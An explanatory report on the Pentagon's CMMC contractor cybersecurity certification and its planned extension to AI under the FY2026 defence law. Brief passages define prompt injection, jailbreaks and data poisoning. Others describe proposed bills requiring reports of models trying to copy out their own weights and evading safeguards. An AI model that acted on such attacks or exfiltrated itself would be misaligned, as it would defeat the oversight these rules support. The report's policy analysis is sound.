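# The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification and its extension to AI development and hosting

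## What CMMC is and what it requires

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the US Department of Defense's programme for checking that the companies it hires protect government information on their own computer networks. It applies to prime contractors, which sign with the Department directly, and to their subcontractors. A contract under the programme requires one of three levels, and a company without the matching status cannot win the work. The Department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, and "the Pentagon" refers to it under either name.

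CMMC's requirements cover measures such as passwords, door locks, network logs and encryption, and none are specific to artificial intelligence. In December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and to build it as an extension of existing schemes, including CMMC. Whether that can work depends a good deal on CMMC's existing rules, which determine what information brings a company into the scheme, what the company must then do, who checks, and how much it may leave unfinished.

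### The information CMMC protects

Federal contract information (FCI) is non-public information that the government provides, or that a company generates for the government, under a contract for a product or service, such as the delivery schedule for an order of uniforms. It excludes simple transactional details, such as those needed to process a payment. The definition appears in the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40*, a July 2026 memo that replaces part of the procurement regulations until the Pentagon formally rewrites them.

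Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is more sensitive. The government holds it, or a company holds or creates it on the government's behalf, and a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to handle it with special safeguards. An engineering drawing of a part for a military aircraft would usually qualify, because it isn't classified but would be useful to a foreign manufacturer. Classified information falls under a separate regime, the National Industrial Security Program, which CMMC does not change.

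Whether CMMC applies to a contractor's system depends on the system's connection to government information, not on the value of the company's own products or designs. *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (eCFR, 2024), the online text of the programme's rule, requires assessment of a system if it processes, stores or transmits FCI or CUI, provides security for systems that handle CUI, or is not isolated from those systems. The rule excludes systems that a contractor runs on the government's behalf, which count as federal systems, and contracts solely for commercially available off-the-shelf goods.

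### The three levels

The Pentagon's programme managers choose the level for each contract. They weigh how critical the mission is, what type of programme or technology the contract supports, how likely someone is to steal the information, and how much damage a security failure would do. Level 2 has two versions with the same requirements, which differ only in who checks compliance.

| Status | Information | Requirements | Who assesses | How often |
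|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (Self) | FCI | 15 | The company itself | Every year |
| Level 2 (Self) | CUI | 110 | The company itself | Every three years |
| Level 2 (C3PAO) | CUI | The same 110 | A private third-party assessor (C3PAO) | Every three years |
| Level 3 (DIBCAC) | CUI in the most critical programmes | 24 on top of the 110 | The Pentagon's own assessment centre (DIBCAC) | Every three years |

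At every level, a senior company official must also affirm each year that the company still complies. The affirmation goes into the Supplier Performance Risk System, the database that contracting officers check before awarding a contract.

Level 1 sets 15 basic security requirements. They include letting only authorised users into a system, verifying who they are, wiping storage media before disposal, escorting visitors, separating publicly accessible systems from internal networks, fixing known flaws and running anti-malware software. Most businesses with a competent IT department already do these things.

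Level 2 has the same 110 requirements as SP 800-171 Revision 2, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard for protecting CUI outside government. NIST has since issued Revision 3, which CMMC does not yet use. The requirements fall into 14 families that vary widely in size.

| Family | Requirements | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 22 | Who may log in, from where, and what each user may do |
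| Awareness and training | 3 | Teaching staff about threats and their own duties |
| Audit and accountability | 9 | Keeping logs and reviewing them |
| Configuration management | 9 | Approved settings and software, control of changes |
| Identification and authentication | 11 | Passwords and multi-factor login |
| Incident response | 3 | Preparing for, handling and reporting incidents |
| Maintenance | 6 | Repair work, on site and remote |
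| Media protection | 9 | Marking, moving and wiping disks and paper |
| Personnel security | 2 | Screening staff, cutting off the access of leavers |
| Physical protection | 6 | Locks, visitors and entry logs |
| Risk assessment | 3 | Reviews of risk, scans for vulnerabilities |
| Security assessment | 4 | Self-checks, plans for repairs, the system security plan |
| System and communications protection | 16 | Network boundaries and encryption |
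| System and information integrity | 7 | Patching, malware protection, watching for attacks |

Each requirement is short, often a single sentence, and an assessor could read many of them generously or strictly. A companion document, NIST SP 800-171A, leaves less room for interpretation by splitting the 110 requirements into 320 assessment objectives. Requirement 3.1.1, for example, is to limit system access to authorised users, processes acting for them, and authorised devices. It has six objectives. Three cover whether the company has identified its authorised users, processes and devices, and three cover whether the system limits access to those users, processes and devices. Failing one objective fails the whole requirement, so a company that restricts access well but has never written down which devices it authorises does not meet 3.1.1. Evidence must also be final, so assessors cannot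 accept drafts, working papers or unapproved policies.

Level 3 adds 24 requirements that the Pentagon selected from NIST SP 800-172, a supplement written to counter advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled, well-funded attackers who keep trying until they succeed. The Pentagon has also set the specific values that the NIST text leaves to each organisation. A Level 3 company must, for instance, run a security operations centre around the clock and keep an incident-response team that it can deploy within 24 hours. It must test its defences by simulated attack at least once a year and hunt for intruders that its existing controls have missed. It must also verify critical software with cryptographic signatures or an equivalent root of trust, and keep a plan for supply-chain risks. Before it can seek Level 3 certification, a company needs final Level 2 certification from a third-party assessor,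 covering at least the same systems, and it must renew both every three years.

A subcontractor's required level depends on the information it handles and on the prime contractor's own requirement. A subcontractor that handles only FCI needs Level 1. One that handles CUI needs at least a Level 2 self-assessment, or a Level 2 third-party assessment if the prime contract requires third-party certification or Level 3. A supplier to a Level 3 programme therefore does not need Level 3 itself, even if it holds some of the same CUI, unless the Pentagon specifically directs otherwise.

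### The duty to protect and the check on it

Separate legal instruments establish Pentagon contractors' duty to protect information and the verification of that duty, but people often use "CMMC" loosely for all of the Pentagon's cybersecurity requirements for contractors.

The duty comes from contract clauses. For FCI, the clause is FAR 52.240-93, which contains the 15 basic requirements and is part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rules for purchasing across the government. For CUI, it is DFARS 252.204-7012, in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's addition to the FAR. Miles & Stockbridge's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’* explains that FAR 52.240-93 was numbered 52.204-21 until a government-wide overhaul, and that the new number entered new solicitations on 1 February 2026. On the same date, the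 clause on government-run assessments changed from DFARS 252.204-7020 to 252.240-7997, and 252.204-7019, on posting self-assessment scores, was removed. The two most important defence clauses, 252.204-7012 and 252.204-7021, kept their numbers. The CMMC rule still cited the old FAR number in June 2026.

Clause 252.204-7012 requires "adequate security" for covered defense information, which in practice means CUI connected with a defence contract. Adequate security is protection proportionate to the likelihood and consequences of loss, misuse or tampering. For a contractor's own systems, the minimum is NIST SP 800-171 Revision 2, and the contractor must do more where it reasonably determines that its circumstances require it. If the contractor puts the information in an outside company's cloud, the cloud must meet security requirements equivalent to the Moderate baseline of FedRAMP, the government's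 authorisation programme for cloud services.

The same clause contains the duty to report incidents. The duty applies when a contractor discovers a cyber incident that affects a system holding covered defense information, the information itself, or the contractor's ability to provide support that the contract designates as operationally critical. The contractor then has to:

- review its systems for evidence of compromise, down to the particular computers, servers, data and user accounts;
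- report the incident to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering it;
- send any malicious software that it isolates to the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center;
- preserve images of the affected systems, and the relevant network-monitoring data, for at least 90 days after the report, so that the Pentagon can ask for them;
- give the Pentagon access to further information or equipment if investigators need it.

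The 72 hours run from discovery, so a company that notices an intrusion eight months after it happened still has the full period to report it. An intrusion elsewhere in the company's network that affects nothing listed in the clause creates no duty under it. Contracting officers may not treat a report as proof in itself that the company's security was inadequate, because a company that expected punishment for every report would have good reason not to look hard for intrusions.

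Verification falls under Part 170 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which sets out the levels, assessors and scoring, and clause DFARS 252.204-7021, which sets the CMMC level required for a particular contract. Before awarding or extending a contract, the contracting officer must check the Supplier Performance Risk System to confirm that the company has a current CMMC status for every system that will handle FCI or CUI. The company must keep that status for the life of the contract.

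Part 170 expressly leaves the duties in the other clauses unchanged. A senior acquisition official may waive CMMC for a contract in very limited circumstances, but the contractor must still protect the information. That duty also remained when the Pentagon suspended the move to compulsory third-party certification in July 2026. The July memo restated the duty under 252.204-7012 in the same list as the suspension. Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026) traces the suspension into the contract rules of that September. *Self Assessment Is Now Written Into the Contract. Your Risk Is Not*, a brief from the software vendor Kiteworks, concludes that the duty remains under the September version too.

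The Pentagon's draft of clause 252.204-7021 would have required contractors to notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of any "lapses in information security", a phrase that nobody had defined. Several companies objected that they already had a 72-hour reporting duty. The Pentagon agreed and dropped the requirement, as it explains in its *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025), the final rule that brought CMMC into contracts.

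### How an assessor scores a company

Level 1 has no score. The company meets all 15 requirements or it fails.

At Level 2 the company starts with 110 points and loses points for each requirement it has not met. Under eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, it loses 5 points for a gap that could lead to significant exploitation of the network or to the theft of CUI, such as failing to run protection against malicious software. It loses 3 points if the effect would be specific and confined, such as when it fails to hold users to the least privilege they need, and 1 point if the effect would be limited or indirect, such as when it fails to limit repeated unsuccessful logins.

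Only two requirements earn partial credit. A company loses 5 points if it has no multi-factor login, and 3 if it uses multi-factor login only for remote and privileged users. It loses 5 points if it does not encrypt CUI where it should, and 3 if it encrypts with a product that isn't validated under FIPS, the federal cryptography standard.

One requirement, the system security plan, has no point value. In this document, a company describes its systems and how it meets each requirement. The assessor cannot complete the assessment without an up-to-date plan.

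Adding up the values in the rule gives the lowest possible score. There are 42 requirements worth 5 points, 14 worth 3 and 51 worth 1, and the two with partial credit can cost up to 5 each:

110 − (42 × 5) − (14 × 3) − (51 × 1) − (2 × 5) = −203

The Department of Defense's slides, *CMMC Alignment NIST Standards*, give the same range of −203 to 110. The heavy deductions are concentrated in a few families, so a company that neglects those families can quickly fall below zero. Access control has seven of the 5-point requirements, configuration management has six, and system and communications protection and system and information integrity have five each.

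To earn final Level 2 status, a company must meet every requirement that applies to it. The score of 88 that the slides describe as the minimum passing score, 80 per cent of 110, is the minimum for *conditional* status, which lets a company win contracts while it meets the remaining requirements. It must list the unmet items in a plan of action, with dates, and close them all within 180 days. A further assessment then covers only those items. The company does this assessment itself if the original was a self-assessment; otherwise a third-party assessor does it. If the company misses the deadline, its conditional status expires, the Pentagon can use its ordinary contract remedies, and the company cannot win further contracts that need the status until it earns a new one. Closing the items later does not extend the certificate, because its three years run from the date of the conditional status.

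The score alone is not enough, because most requirements cannot go into a plan of action at all. Under the rule in eCFR, only 1-point requirements qualify, along with encryption that is in use but lacks FIPS validation. The rule then removes six requirements by name:

- control of connections to external systems;
- control of information posted on public systems;
- escorting visitors;
- logs of physical access;
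- management of physical access devices, such as keys and locks;
- the system security plan.

That leaves 47 of the 110 requirements that a company may postpone. Apart from the security plan, the excluded items are exactly the Level 1 safeguards worth only 1 point at Level 2. The other Level 1 safeguards are worth 3 or 5 points, so they already can't be postponed. A company therefore can't hold even conditional Level 2 status without meeting all the Level 1 safeguards.

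Under this combination of rules, a company can score higher than another and get a worse result. A company that meets every requirement except malware protection scores 105 and gets no status, while one with 22 unmet 1-point requirements scores 88 and, if none of them is on the excluded list, can win contracts for the next six months. This is defensible, since one serious weakness is more useful to an attacker than 22 small ones. But a buyer can learn rather little from a score alone, and anyone who adds requirements to the scheme will have to decide how many points each is worth and whether companies may postpone meeting it.

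A company can sometimes meet a requirement without fully implementing it. A requirement counts as met if it does not apply, as with rules for public-facing systems at a company that has none, or if the Pentagon's chief information officer has accepted an alternative measure as equally effective and nothing has changed since. It may also count as met if the company has equipment that it cannot feasibly bring into line, such as a machine that must copy the configuration of a system already in the field, and the security plan describes this as an enduring exception. A requirement with a temporary deficiency may count as met if the problem arose after the company put the requirement in place and a repair is under way. The rule gives the example of validated encryption software that needs a security patch when the patched version has not yet been validated. The company can install the patch and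 still meet the requirement.

Scoring is simpler at Level 3, where each of the 24 requirements is worth one point. Conditional status again needs 80 per cent, or at least 20 points. Seven requirements must be met before conditional status is granted, including those for the security operations centre and the incident-response team, and both supply-chain requirements.

### From self-attestation to Phase 1

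Defense contractors had to meet cybersecurity requirements long before the Pentagon created CMMC to check that they did. Clause 252.204-7012 gave them until 31 December 2017 to implement NIST SP 800-171. For contracts awarded before October 2017, they also had to tell the Pentagon within 30 days of the award which requirements they had not yet implemented. Beyond that, the Pentagon relied largely on self-attestation, accepting a company's agreement to the clause as assurance that it complied.

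In the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2020, Congress directed the Pentagon to develop a "consistent, comprehensive framework" for the cybersecurity of the defence industry. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) cites this mandate as part of its basis. The first version of CMMC, now known as CMMC 1.0, came out in January 2020. It had five levels, added practices beyond the NIST standards, and would have required outside assessments of every contractor that handled FCI or CUI.

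An interim rule of September 2020 brought CMMC 1.0 into the procurement regulations. It also required companies to score themselves against SP 800-171 and post the result, even if the score was low. This self-assessment was a more modest requirement and took effect sooner. McDermott's *CMMC Level 2*, a law firm's guide, dates it to November 2020 and notes that it used the same 110-point scale that CMMC uses now, with the same deductions of 1, 3 and 5 points.

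The Biden administration paused the certification part and in November 2021 announced CMMC 2.0. This version cut the five levels to three, replaced CMMC's own practices with the NIST requirements, and allowed self-assessment at Level 1 and for part of Level 2. It also introduced the limited plans of action. The binding rules took another four years. The Pentagon proposed the programme rule in December 2023 and published the final text on 15 October 2024, with effect from 16 December. It proposed the matching contract rule separately, received comments from 97 respondents, and published the final version on 10 September 2025.

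In the meantime, the 2020 interim rule was still in force, with a requirement due to apply from 1 October 2025. The Pentagon had to postpone the requirement by memo, as Friedman (2025) reported in *DOD issues class deviation to postpone CMMC requirement from 2020* a week before the new rule came out.

The rule provides for four phases, a year apart. Only Phase 1, which began on 10 November 2025, has taken effect. In this phase the Pentagon mainly asks for self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2, though it may require a third-party certificate where it sees a need. Phase 2 was to make third-party certification a normal condition of award for Level 2 contracts, Phase 3 to bring in Level 3 across all contracts that call for it, and Phase 4 to extend the requirements to every applicable contract, including options on old ones.

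### Three terms from AI

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can usually run the model. The training pipeline is the data, code, machines and steps that produce the weights. Hosting means storing a trained model and running it for users, including the interface they use. For example, a contractor might train a model on aircraft maintenance records, keep the resulting file on its servers and let mechanics query the model through a web page. The records and training code are part of the pipeline, the file contains the weights, and the servers and web page are the hosting.

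## What the 2025 defence law asks for on AI security

The order to extend CMMC to AI is in Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual law that sets defence policy. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), from an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text, which took effect on 18 December 2025. The section directs the Secretary of Defense to write a framework of security standards and best practices for the AI that the Pentagon acquires, but contains no security controls itself. The Secretary must then make contractors follow those practices, by amending the DFARS or by "other similar action". The rest of the section mostly sets out what the framework, which doesn't exist yet, must cover and how the Pentagon must choose its requirements.

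### The seven aspects of security

The framework must cover all relevant aspects of the security of the Pentagon's AI systems. Congress lists seven:

- risks to and from the Pentagon's own workforce, including insider threats;
- training, from general awareness of AI security to the education of specialists;
- supply-chain risks, such as counterfeit parts and data poisoning, which means planting examples in training data so that the model learns behaviour the attacker wants;
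- adversarial tampering with AI systems;
- unintended exposure or theft of AI systems or data;
- the running of security over time, including governance, continuous monitoring and incident reporting;
- an evaluation of commercial products for monitoring and assessing AI systems.

The law's list mixes threats, such as theft, tampering and poisoned data, with responses to threats, such as training and monitoring. It also includes the evaluation of commercial products, which is market research for the Pentagon to do and not a requirement a contractor could comply with. Whoever writes the framework therefore can't turn the list directly into families of requirements like the 14 at CMMC Level 2.

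The item on insiders names only the Pentagon's workforce, although the people best placed to copy a model's weights or alter its training data mostly work for the company that built it. The items on theft and tampering are broad enough to cover these employees, and the list is not exhaustive, so the Pentagon could still require contractors to vet and monitor their staff. But Congress did not explicitly ask for that, and some proposals it has considered since would address contractors' insiders directly.

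### Protection in proportion to harm

Security under the framework must be proportional to the national security or foreign policy risks that would follow if someone stole the AI or tampered with it. These two risks can differ for the same model. Suppose one contractor supplies a small model that ranks aircraft parts by how soon they will fail, and another supplies a leading general-purpose model that staff use to draft emails. A thief would gain little from the first, but an attacker who altered it could ground aircraft or keep unsafe ones flying. Tampering with the email service might do modest damage, but theft of the model's weights could give a foreign state one of the most capable models in the world. The second model therefore needs more protection than the Pentagon's own use of it would suggest.

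This departs from CMMC, which covers a company when its systems hold government information. It also fits poorly with the opening of Section 1513, which gives the purpose as mitigating risks to the Pentagon "from the use of such technologies". A stolen model still works for its rightful user, so on a narrow reading of that purpose, theft matters only if it helps an attacker against the Pentagon's systems. The clauses on proportionality and theft make a wider reading, in which theft matters in itself, more convincing, since foreign policy risks would hardly belong in a rule concerned only with whether the Pentagon's software works properly.

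### Building on CMMC

The framework must, "to the maximum extent feasible", draw on existing cybersecurity documents, including the NIST Special Publication 800 series, and extend or augment the Pentagon's existing frameworks, including CMMC. The 800 series covers much more than SP 800-171, so Congress has not limited the Pentagon to that document's 110 requirements.

*CMMC for AI?* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the section as directing the Pentagon to incorporate the framework into the DFARS and CMMC. That fairly summarizes the likely result, but the text allows more discretion. The Pentagon could decide that CMMC is a feasible base for some requirements but not others, and CMMC is only one of the frameworks it may extend.

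Two other instructions make extending CMMC to AI harder. First, contract requirements must, where practicable, be "narrowly tailored" to the technologies that a company develops, deploys, stores or hosts, and calibrated to those different tasks. A firm that only stores a trained model, for example, should not have to meet rules written for training one. CMMC does not divide its requirements this way, and every company at Level 2 faces the same 110, though it can mark some as not applicable. Second, any extra requirements for the most sensitive systems should, where feasible, be general enough to cover all of the Pentagon's software, though they may include AI-specific components.

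So the Pentagon has to extend a uniform scheme, write its strictest additions for software in general, and tailor the result to particular AI work. It could probably do all three by adding sets of requirements to CMMC and applying only the sets that match a company's tasks. But a company's level would then no longer show by itself which requirements the company had met.

### The most capable systems

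The framework must use risk assessments and threat reporting to give priority to the most capable AI systems, those likely to interest attackers most. For these systems, the strictest requirements must provide security "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". Under federal law, national security systems are those that handle classified information or serve purposes such as intelligence, weapons and the command of forces.

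CMMC was not designed for security that high, since even Level 3 protects only unclassified information. A framework that extended CMMC would need a new tier above Level 3, and much of that tier's content would come from rules outside CMMC.

The demand also covers copies of a model that the Pentagon doesn't run. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), an article in the trade publication DefenseScoop, reports that the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026 with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to deploy their AI on its classified networks. Copies on those networks already have the protection of national security systems. But the developer keeps the same weights, or closely related ones, on its own machines, where it trains the next version and serves its commercial customers. Guarding only the Pentagon's copy would do little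 to stop a thief who could take the developer's. Strong protection is likely to cost most on the developer's machines, because a company can't easily cut them off from the outside world and still run a public service from them.

### The cost of slowing AI

When the Pentagon turns the framework into contract requirements, it must consider their costs and benefits for itself, for national security and for US technological leadership. Where feasible, it must design the requirements so that it can compare competing options openly. It must also weigh how much the requirements would slow AI development and deployment against how much they would reduce security risks.

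Section 1513 requires the Secretary to ensure strict protection for the most capable AI systems, under the subsection that sets out the framework and its top tier. A separate subsection on contract requirements has the Secretary weigh whether the terms needed for that protection would slow AI too much. The section does not rank these duties or explain how to weigh the effects. The Pentagon could therefore cite the second duty to justify light requirements or the first to justify heavy ones.

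In *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) interpret Section 1513 as addressing security risks at least as much as delay, but they expect the Pentagon to favour speed. They cite the AI strategy memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026, three weeks after the law took effect. It said that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. The memo is a general strategy, not a decision about Section 1513, but it is good evidence of how the Pentagon's leadership would decide what Congress left open.

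Security requirements can weaken American technological leadership by delaying developers, but they can also protect it by making theft less likely, since a rival that steals a finished model gets the result without paying for the research. Weighing these effects would require estimates of how likely theft is with and without each requirement, and of how many weeks or months each requirement would delay developers.

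### Who must comply, and by when

Section 1513 has limits largely because it works through procurement, and a contract term binds only a company that agrees to it. The section covers entities that develop, deploy, store or host AI under "a contract or other agreement" with the Pentagon. It applies only to AI that the Pentagon acquires, but its coverage of that AI extends well back into development, to the source code, weights, methods, data and evaluation software. A developer that sells nothing to the Pentagon has no duties under the section, however capable its models are.

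Coverage can therefore change with commercial and political relations. Vincent reports that the May agreements left out Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, after a dispute over its restrictions on military use. If such a developer had no remaining agreement with the Pentagon, the Pentagon could not use Section 1513 to make the developer protect its model weights better. Crowell & Moring still expect some effect beyond the defence sector, because the Pentagon buys so much that its rules could become the industry's standard. This wider effect seems more likely for measures that a company applies to its whole network than for those it can confine to a separate system for defence work.

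Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. Its only deadline was for a status update to the congressional defence committees within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. The framework must include an implementation plan with timelines, milestones, funding and measures of progress, so the Pentagon sets its own timetable. Neighbouring sections are stricter. Section 1533, for example, gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to finish a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses. Crowell & Moring cite CMMC's slow start as a warning and note that many contractors were still unprepared when it took effect.

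### What the Pentagon has delivered

By early December 2026, no draft of the framework was publicly known and no public copy of the June update had been found. The Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets*, an opinion article on the section, noted that the deadline had passed and argued that the contents of the framework mattered more than the report about it. The Pentagon may still have met its deadline, because the update goes to committees and the law does not require anyone to publish it. Without either document, companies have only the text of the statute to prepare for.

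Section 1512 of the same act covers the Pentagon's own practices and does set deadlines. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the Secretary had 180 days to develop and implement a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity and governance of AI. The policy must address threats that Section 1513 does not name. These include prompt injection, in which an attacker gets a model to follow instructions by placing them in text it will read; jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards; model extraction, which can reproduce a model's abilities from its answers; and serialization attacks, which hide malicious code in a saved model file.

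The Secretary also had to review the Pentagon's AI security and report to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report had to identify gaps in existing measures, assess the risks from authorised and unauthorised AI software, and recommend action. Three weeks before the deadline, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the report as still owed. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since delivered it or finished the policy.

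Section 1513 contains the instruction to extend existing cybersecurity frameworks, although the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), a briefing from Congress's research arm, attributes it to Section 1512. Section 1512 calls for the adoption of industry-recognised frameworks, so a finished policy under that section would not determine what contractors must do under CMMC. A good gap analysis would still help whoever writes the contractors' requirements by showing which attacks the Pentagon's current rules miss.

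### Support and doubts

The framework was already in the bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved by 26 votes to 1 in July 2025, according to Mondaq's *AI Implications in Senate and House Committees' Versions of FY 2026 NDAA*. The vote was on the whole $925 billion defence bill, so it is weak evidence of what members thought of this provision.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied for Section 1513, argues that the section closes a dangerous gap. It says that people often overlook risks to hardware and supply chains, and that a procurement requirement gives vendors a commercial reason to build security in from the start. The argument about commercial incentives is persuasive for companies that want defence work. The group also says the section establishes baseline protections against model theft and data poisoning, but the section won't do that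 until the Pentagon writes the framework and puts it into contracts.

The doubts are mostly about execution. Basumallik and colleagues think Congress may have to press hard for a rigorous cost-benefit analysis, through the June update and other oversight. CMMC also looks like a less stable base since the July 2026 suspension. People who think CMMC already costs too much for the security it provides have reason to worry about extending it to AI.

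### The voluntary order of June 2026

While the Pentagon was due to report on Section 1513, President Trump took a different approach to the developers of the most capable models. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, required agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

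Trump had pulled an earlier version of the order amid concerns that it could hinder US competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) argues that the final version is still significant because, though voluntary in form, it creates lasting government structures and is the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release.

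The order does not depend on a Pentagon contract, so it can reach developers that Section 1513 cannot, but they can decline to participate. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined and relies on existing funds.

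Even with full participation, the order would not replace Section 1513. It gives the government early access to learn what a model can do, but sets no minimum security for the machines where the developer keeps the weights. The NSA's threshold could still help the Pentagon identify the "most highly capable" systems for its top tier, although a test of cyber skills would miss a model that was valuable to steal for other reasons.

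The Congressional Research Service reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June, known as NSPM-11, directs the Pentagon and other agencies to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the memorandum also gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update procurement for "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models. The security framework for the same purchases has no deadline.

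### The bills of 2026

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on the day Trump signed the order. The bill would require companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon to report incidents including theft of weights, attempts by a model to copy out its own weights, poisoned training data, tampering with safety filters, and newly discovered dangerous behaviour. PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, gives the reporting deadlines as 72 hours for some incidents and seven days for others, and lists no cosponsors. The bill also restricts autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, which gives opponents more to object to than the security provisions alone.

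In October, Gillibrand and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. As Vincent describes it, the bill would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions. They would have to disclose:

- their security policies and practices for their models;
- who has access to model weights and training;
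- suspected incidents, including theft or sabotage of data or models;
- past evasions of safeguards and unprompted actions by their models.

Each company would certify at least every 90 days that its information was still accurate and complete. It would report national security incidents, such as theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovery, and material vulnerabilities within seven days of finding that they were material. Banks told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon needs this visibility to stop insider threats. Gillibrand was concerned that the Pentagon is deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails".

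Clause 252.204-7012 already requires contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, but the duty largely depends on whether government information is involved. It usually would not cover the theft of a commercial model from a system that held no such information. The Banks–Gillibrand bill would extend reporting to those thefts for the largest suppliers, but its security guidance is voluntary, so it would not require any particular level of protection. Its $100 million threshold would also exclude a small company that trains a sensitive model for a weapon, even though Section 1513's proportionality test might subject that company to some of the strictest requirements.

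The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, offered in June, would have the Pentagon advise AI contractors on vetting staff, controlling access and detecting insider threats. It relies on guidance alone and expressly lets contractors choose whether to follow it.

Any of these ideas would most likely become law through the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2027, which does not yet have a final text. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that this version would create a programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon. The House Armed Services Committee's version also had a framework for deploying AI models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services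 Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

The Senate version would require the Pentagon to write security standards for AI agents, which are systems that take actions on a user's behalf. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary lists this provision, along with grants to help small businesses and companies new to defence work pay for CMMC Level 2 certification. The summary's section on cybersecurity and AI mentions no deadline for the Section 1513 framework. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) also notes a proposed change to the DFARS that would stop companies from disclosing government data without authority or using it to train commercial models. This change would protect the Pentagon's data from the developer, whereas Section 1513 mainly aims to protect the AI from outsiders.

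The Senate failed to open debate on its bill in July, when a procedural vote received 50 votes in favour and 46 against. Democrats objected to military action involving Iran and to the overall level of spending. On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still described the act's future as uncertain, with a compromise yet to be negotiated and Democrats about to take control of both chambers. Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to resolve the act and the defence spending bill together, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

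## Deciding which AI assets and companies are covered

The Pentagon has to decide which machines, files and companies its AI security controls will apply to before it can choose the controls. CMMC calls this coverage the assessment scope, meaning the systems, people and places that an assessment examines. CMMC bases that scope on where government information goes in a contractor's systems, whereas Section 1513 protects things the developer usually made and owns, such as a model's weights and source code. If the Pentagon added AI controls but kept CMMC's scoping rules, the controls would miss many of the most valuable models, because these are often stored on systems that hold no government information.

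### Why a commercial model usually falls outside CMMC

If a developer trained a general-purpose model on its own data, with its own money, before it signed any agreement with the Pentagon, the model's weights aren't FCI, because the government didn't provide them and the developer didn't generate them under a government contract. They aren't CUI either. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), the rule that governs CUI across the executive branch, excludes information that a private organisation keeps in its own systems, unless the information came from an agency or the organisation created or holds it for one. An agency can't use its general power to manage risk to treat the weights as CUI, because the rule requires a more specific legal basis.

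The answer can change when the Pentagon pays for the training. A contractor that trains a target-recognition model under a Pentagon contract creates the weights for the government, so they would normally be FCI unless the Pentagon intends to publish them. They would be CUI if they fit a recognised category. The National Archives, which runs the CUI programme, lists more than 100 types, according to Federal News Network's *CMMC review* (2026). One covers controlled technical information from defence work and is the most likely category for a military model.

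During the rulemaking, companies asked whether CMMC's exemption for commercially available off-the-shelf items covers any firm that sells generally in the commercial market. The Department of Defense replied that the exemption covers only awards made exclusively for items that meet the definition in the procurement regulations. Broadly, such an item is sold in substantial quantities in the commercial market and is provided to the government without modification.

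The exemption therefore depends on the purchase, not the seller. A licence for a standard model that the Pentagon runs itself would probably qualify. The same model tuned to the Pentagon's documents would not, and neither would an order that combined the licence with custom integration work. Access to a model on the developer's own servers is harder to classify, because it is more like a service than an item.

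The exemption matters little for model weights because, even without it, CMMC would cover a developer's training cluster only if it held FCI or CUI. The exemption mainly spares sellers of standard products from assessing the ordinary business systems that hold their contract information.

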